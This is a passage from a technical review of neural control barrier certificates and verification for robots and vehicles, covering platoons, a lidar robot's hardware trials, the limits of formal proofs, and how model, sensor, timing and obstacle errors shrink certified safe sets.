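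Lane keeping needs fewer state variables, which makes exact methods possible. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) uses two state variables for a car 2 metres wide travelling at 6 m/s in a lane 3.5 metres wide, which leaves 0.75 metres on each side. The neural network, with hidden layers of 8 and 4 neurons, models the car's dynamics and is not the certificate, so the computed set is safe for the real car only to the extent that the network matches the car's actual dynamics.

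*Extracting Exact Lie Derivatives Without Backpropagation* (2026) uses a neural lane-keeping barrier for a car with four state variables. The network imitates a known formula, and the test at 10,000 states measures the rounding error of the program that evaluates the network. These errors are tiny compared with the width of a lane, but they matter in principle because proofs usually treat the network as an exact function of real numbers, while the car's computer rounds.

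### Many machines at once

A single certificate for a whole group of robots has to cover a state that grows with every robot added. The usual solution is to give each robot its own function of its state and its neighbours' states. GCBF+ (Songyuan Zhang and co-authors, 2025) does this with a graph neural network that applies the same weights to every robot, so the group can grow after training. In *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026) object that GCBF+ has no formal verification and ignores cooperation. In the introduction to their 2022 survey, Dawson and colleagues call an earlier method for more than 1,000 robots "provably safe", but they later list its guarantee among the probabilistic ones.

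In Zhou and colleagues' version, the rate of change of robot i's function bᵢ must satisfy

ḃᵢ ≥ Σ μᵢⱼbⱼ

where the sum covers the robot and its neighbours, and μᵢⱼ is never negative for a neighbour j. Suppose all the functions are zero or positive and bᵢ has just reached zero. Every remaining term in the sum is then zero or positive, so bᵢ cannot fall, and the group stays safe. The neighbours' terms make this condition stricter than an ordinary control barrier function (CBF) condition, because inside the safe set they can only raise the right-hand side.

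Zhou and colleagues applied this to a platoon, a line of cars that follow one another. Each car has two state variables, its speed and the gap to the car in front. Training and checking with Marabou took 2,223 seconds on average for three cars and 7,207 for six, and timed out for 30 and 300. They therefore reused the three-car certificate for the longer platoons, which took no extra computing time.

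The theorem behind this reuse, as printed, justifies shortening a proved platoon but not extending it. It requires a map that sends each car in the new platoon to a different car in the proved one, which is impossible when the new platoon has 30 cars and the proved one has three. A correct argument may well exist for safety. If every car in the long platoon has the same dynamics, controller and surroundings as some car in the short one, its safety condition holds for the same reason. Zhou and colleagues also claim that the platoon settles at its target speed, which would need a separate argument because it depends on how disturbances travel down the whole line.

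Two of the conditions the checker must verify also conflict. The function has to be at least some positive constant at every allowed state and negative at every unsafe one. A neural network is continuous and cannot jump from one to the other, so the successful checks presumably left out a strip between the two regions.

In simulation, the average time to collision improved only slightly, from 27.4 with the original controller to 27.9 with the certificates, while the error in following the target speed rose by 12 per cent. In a second test, four wheeled robots reached their goals in formation and avoided three round obstacles.

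### A robot that left the simulator

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 500 trials on a real robot, far more than the other hardware studies here. The method trains a controller to turn 20 lidar distances and a few other numbers into a speed and a turning rate, and checks the controller after training. It does not use a barrier function.

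The check first uses a program called POLAR to compute guaranteed limits on the controller's output when each input may be off by up to 0.01. It then picks nine combinations of speed and turning rate within those limits and simulates each one until the next control step. A state counts as safe if none of the nine leads to a collision. He and colleagues state that only the limits on the output are proved and that the rest is "not a formal proof of closed-loop safety".

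| | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| Collided | 1.7% | 8.0% |
| Share of states that passed the check | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| Share that passed, in runs ending in a collision | 94.4% | 91.0% |

The collision rate rose almost fivefold, to about 40 in 500 trials, while the share of safe states stayed the same. He and colleagues take the steady share as a sign that the controller keeps its verified margins in the real world. A more natural reading is that the check misses what causes the collisions. It covers only the next control step, so a robot heading for a wall passes until it is very close. The first candidate for the car, b = d, had the same defect. Part of the increase may come from the change of robot, from a simulated TurtleBot3 to a real Clearpath Jackal.

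The check is still useful for comparing controllers before deployment. One rival method had a lower average cost in training than He and colleagues' method, but fewer of its states passed the check and it collided more often in simulation. The check takes 2.5 seconds per state, which is too slow to run while the robot drives, and He and colleagues had to keep the hidden layers to 26 neurons to use POLAR.

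### Where the proofs stop

The table sets these cases beside those from earlier sections, with the size of the network's hidden layers for some of them.

| System | State variables | Evidence | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft at constant speed (64 + 64 neurons) | 3 | proof | nonlinear model |
| Cart-pole (64 + 64) | 4 | proof for a limited range of states | nonlinear model |
| Spacecraft (three layers of 32) | 6 | proof | linearised model |
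| Test system without an input (four layers of 16) | 8 | proof | linear model |
| Platoon of three cars | 2 per car | reported proof | learned copy of a linear model |
| Three cars that must not collide | 9 | statistical guarantee | simulation |
| Two racing drones | 12 | statistical guarantee | simulation |
| Race car | 6 | 200 test runs at each speed | simulation |
| Car with tyre friction and load transfer (64 + 64) | 7 | test | simulation |
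| Drone with a pendulum | 10 | test at sampled states | simulation |
| F-16 | 16 | test | simulation |
| Car at one-tenth scale | 12 | test in two layouts | hardware |
| Wheeled robot with lidar (layers of 26) | 26 inputs | proved output limits, 500 trials | hardware |

The verification papers suggest that proofs cover small networks and few state variables, and the table supports the limit on state variables well. No robot or vehicle in the table with nonlinear dynamics and more than four state variables has a complete proof. The proofs in six and eight dimensions are for linear models. None of the hardware results involves a proved certificate, and neither does the one manipulator, Cao and colleagues' simulated arm, which relied on alarms.

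Network size limits proofs less than it used to. In their 2022 survey, Dawson and colleagues reported proofs for networks of 16 and 30 neurons and knew of no method that scaled beyond about 100. Since then, exact checkers have handled 1,024 neurons and bound propagation 512, both on systems with two state variables. The cart-pole certificate and the still unproved one for the seven-variable car, a Lyapunov function for path following, both have two hidden layers of 64 neurons. They differ mainly in the car's three extra state variables and more complicated dynamics. Large networks are still a problem in higher dimensions. SEEV, for example, timed out on a satellite certificate.

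### What a proof assumes about the machine

A proved certificate applies to a model. It protects the real machine only if the model is accurate, the sensors report the true state, the controller reacts quickly enough and the obstacles are where the model puts them. Each assumption has a repair, and each repair shrinks the certified set. For the car at 20 m/s, where the perfect certificate requires 33.3 metres, the cost might look like this:

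| What may go wrong | Extra distance needed |
|---|---|
| The brakes deliver only 5 m/s² instead of 6 | 6.7 m |
| The measured distance is off by up to 0.5 m and the speed by up to 0.5 m/s | 2.2 m |
| The car accelerates at 6 m/s² for another 0.1 s before the brakes respond | 4.1 m |
| The obstacle approaches at up to 2 m/s | 6.7 m |

All four together raise the required distance to about 56 metres. The combined increase is slightly more than the sum of the separate increases, because a longer braking time also gives the obstacle more time to approach.

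### Errors in the model

If the filter relies on braking of 6 m/s² but the brakes deliver only 5, a car on the edge of the certified set hits the obstacle at about 8 m/s. Proving the certificate for the worst case fixes this and gives b = d − v²/10.

The robust condition of Dawson and colleagues extends this to several uncertain quantities. They assume that the dynamics depend linearly on these quantities. For a given state and input, the rate of change of b is then also linear in them, so it is lowest at some combination of their extreme values. An input that satisfies the condition at every such combination also satisfies it for all values in between. Two uncertain quantities require only four checks.

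The same input has to work for all the extremes, because the real one is unknown. The published definition is slightly weaker and requires only that each extreme have some suitable input. The filter uses a single input for all of them, so a certificate could meet the definition and still leave the filter without a solution. In the experiments, some machines also stopped slightly away from the goal, because no single input holds the machine still for every possible value of the uncertain parameters.

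A proof that relies on a learned model also needs a limit on the model's error. Zhou and colleagues add L·ε to the required rate of change, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the certificate and ε is the largest difference between the learned and the true velocity. But they measure ε only on a grid of states, so the proof also needs a limit on how much the error can change between grid points. Vamsi and colleagues instead bound how far the filter's input after one time step can be from the input the true model would give. They report that the race car kept its advantage under large errors in friction, which is encouraging but was again only tested, not proved.

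The form of the error is sometimes unknown in advance. The survey describes methods that learn the error from data collected on the real machine and correct the filter. This avoids a large permanent margin, but the machine has to operate while the correction is still poor.

### Errors in the measurements

The filter computes b from the measured state. If the measured distance is 0.5 metres too long and the measured speed 0.5 m/s too low, the car can already be outside the certified set while the filter still classifies it as safe. The simplest repair is to evaluate the certificate at the worst state compatible with the measurement. Here that means subtracting 0.5 metres from the distance and adding 0.5 m/s to the speed, which at a measured 20 m/s reduces the safety margin by 0.5 + (20.5² − 20²)/12, or 2.2 metres.

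For a general certificate, the survey by Dawson and colleagues cites 2020 work by Sarah Dean and co-authors. Given a known limit on the estimation error, they use the Lipschitz constants of the barrier function b and its rate of change to tighten the CBF condition so that it also holds for the true state. As of 2022, Dawson and colleagues knew of no published method that trained a network to meet the tightened condition.

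With a camera or lidar there may be no state estimate. One of the survey's case studies is a wheeled robot whose certificate takes lidar distances directly. The researchers trained it in a single randomly generated environment and then ran it on a real robot, which avoided an obstacle thrown into its path. The condition on such a certificate depends on what the lidar will measure next, which the robot can only approximate from its current readings. A wall that comes into view round a corner makes the shortest distance drop suddenly, whatever the robot does. *Neural Process-Based Reactive Controller for Autonomous Racing* (2026) uses a hand-written barrier on the shortest lidar distance, and according to the paper the classical invariance guarantee does not apply to it.

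### The time between control steps

The theory assumes that the controller reacts continuously, but a real controller computes an input and holds it for a fraction of a second before computing the next. This can make a car unsafe even when the certificate is correct. Suppose the car drives at 20 m/s with b = 1 metre, α(b) = 20b and a control step of 0.1 seconds. The filter allows b to fall at 20 m/s, so it permits the car to coast. By the next step the car has travelled 2 metres, b is −1, and the car can no longer stop in time.

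One way to prevent this overshoot is to use a less steep α. If α(b) = γb and the control step lasts T seconds, b cannot fall by much more than γTb within a step, so it is enough to keep γ somewhat below 1/T, which is 10 per second for T = 0.1. The car's certified set does not shrink, but the filter has to intervene earlier.

For more complicated systems, designers add a margin to the rate condition. Zhou and colleagues need one because Marabou checks their system in discrete steps. With the model error left out, it is

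½T(L·K + J)M

where M is the greatest speed of the state, K limits how fast the velocity changes from state to state, and J does the same for the rate of change of b. A similar bound covers an input that the controller holds between steps. (The printed theorem counts only the car's own speed in M, while the proof includes its neighbours' speeds as well.)

The perfect car certificate has no slack, so it fails this test for every T. Subtracting another c·v gives

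b = d − v²/12 − cv

which rises at 6c under full braking. With T = 0.1 the margin comes to about 4.4 m/s, so c has to be at least 0.73 seconds. The certificate then requires 14.6 metres more at 20 m/s. Working through the actual worst case gave 4.1 metres, so the general formula gives up more than three times the distance that the delay requires.

### Obstacles that don't match the description

The certificate for the stopped obstacle fails if the obstacle moves. If it can approach at up to w m/s, the car needs a further w·v/a metres, which is how far the obstacle can travel while the car brakes. At w = 2 this is 6.7 metres. With this distance added, the certificate guarantees only that the car stops before the obstacle reaches it, since the obstacle may keep coming. No certificate holds if an obstacle appears inside the stopping distance, so the proof also depends on the sensors' range.

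Two obstacles can cause the filter to fail even if neither moves. Vamsi and colleagues' filter has a separate barrier constraint for each nearby obstacle, and they computed the training labels around one obstacle at a time. A car heading for a gap that is too narrow may be able to avoid the left obstacle by swerving right and the right one by swerving left. Both barrier functions are then positive, indicating safety, although the car is about to crash. A proof would have to cover the minimum of the two functions for every arrangement of obstacles the car might meet. This would add two position variables per obstacle on a flat track, so two obstacles would raise the race car's state variables from six to ten.
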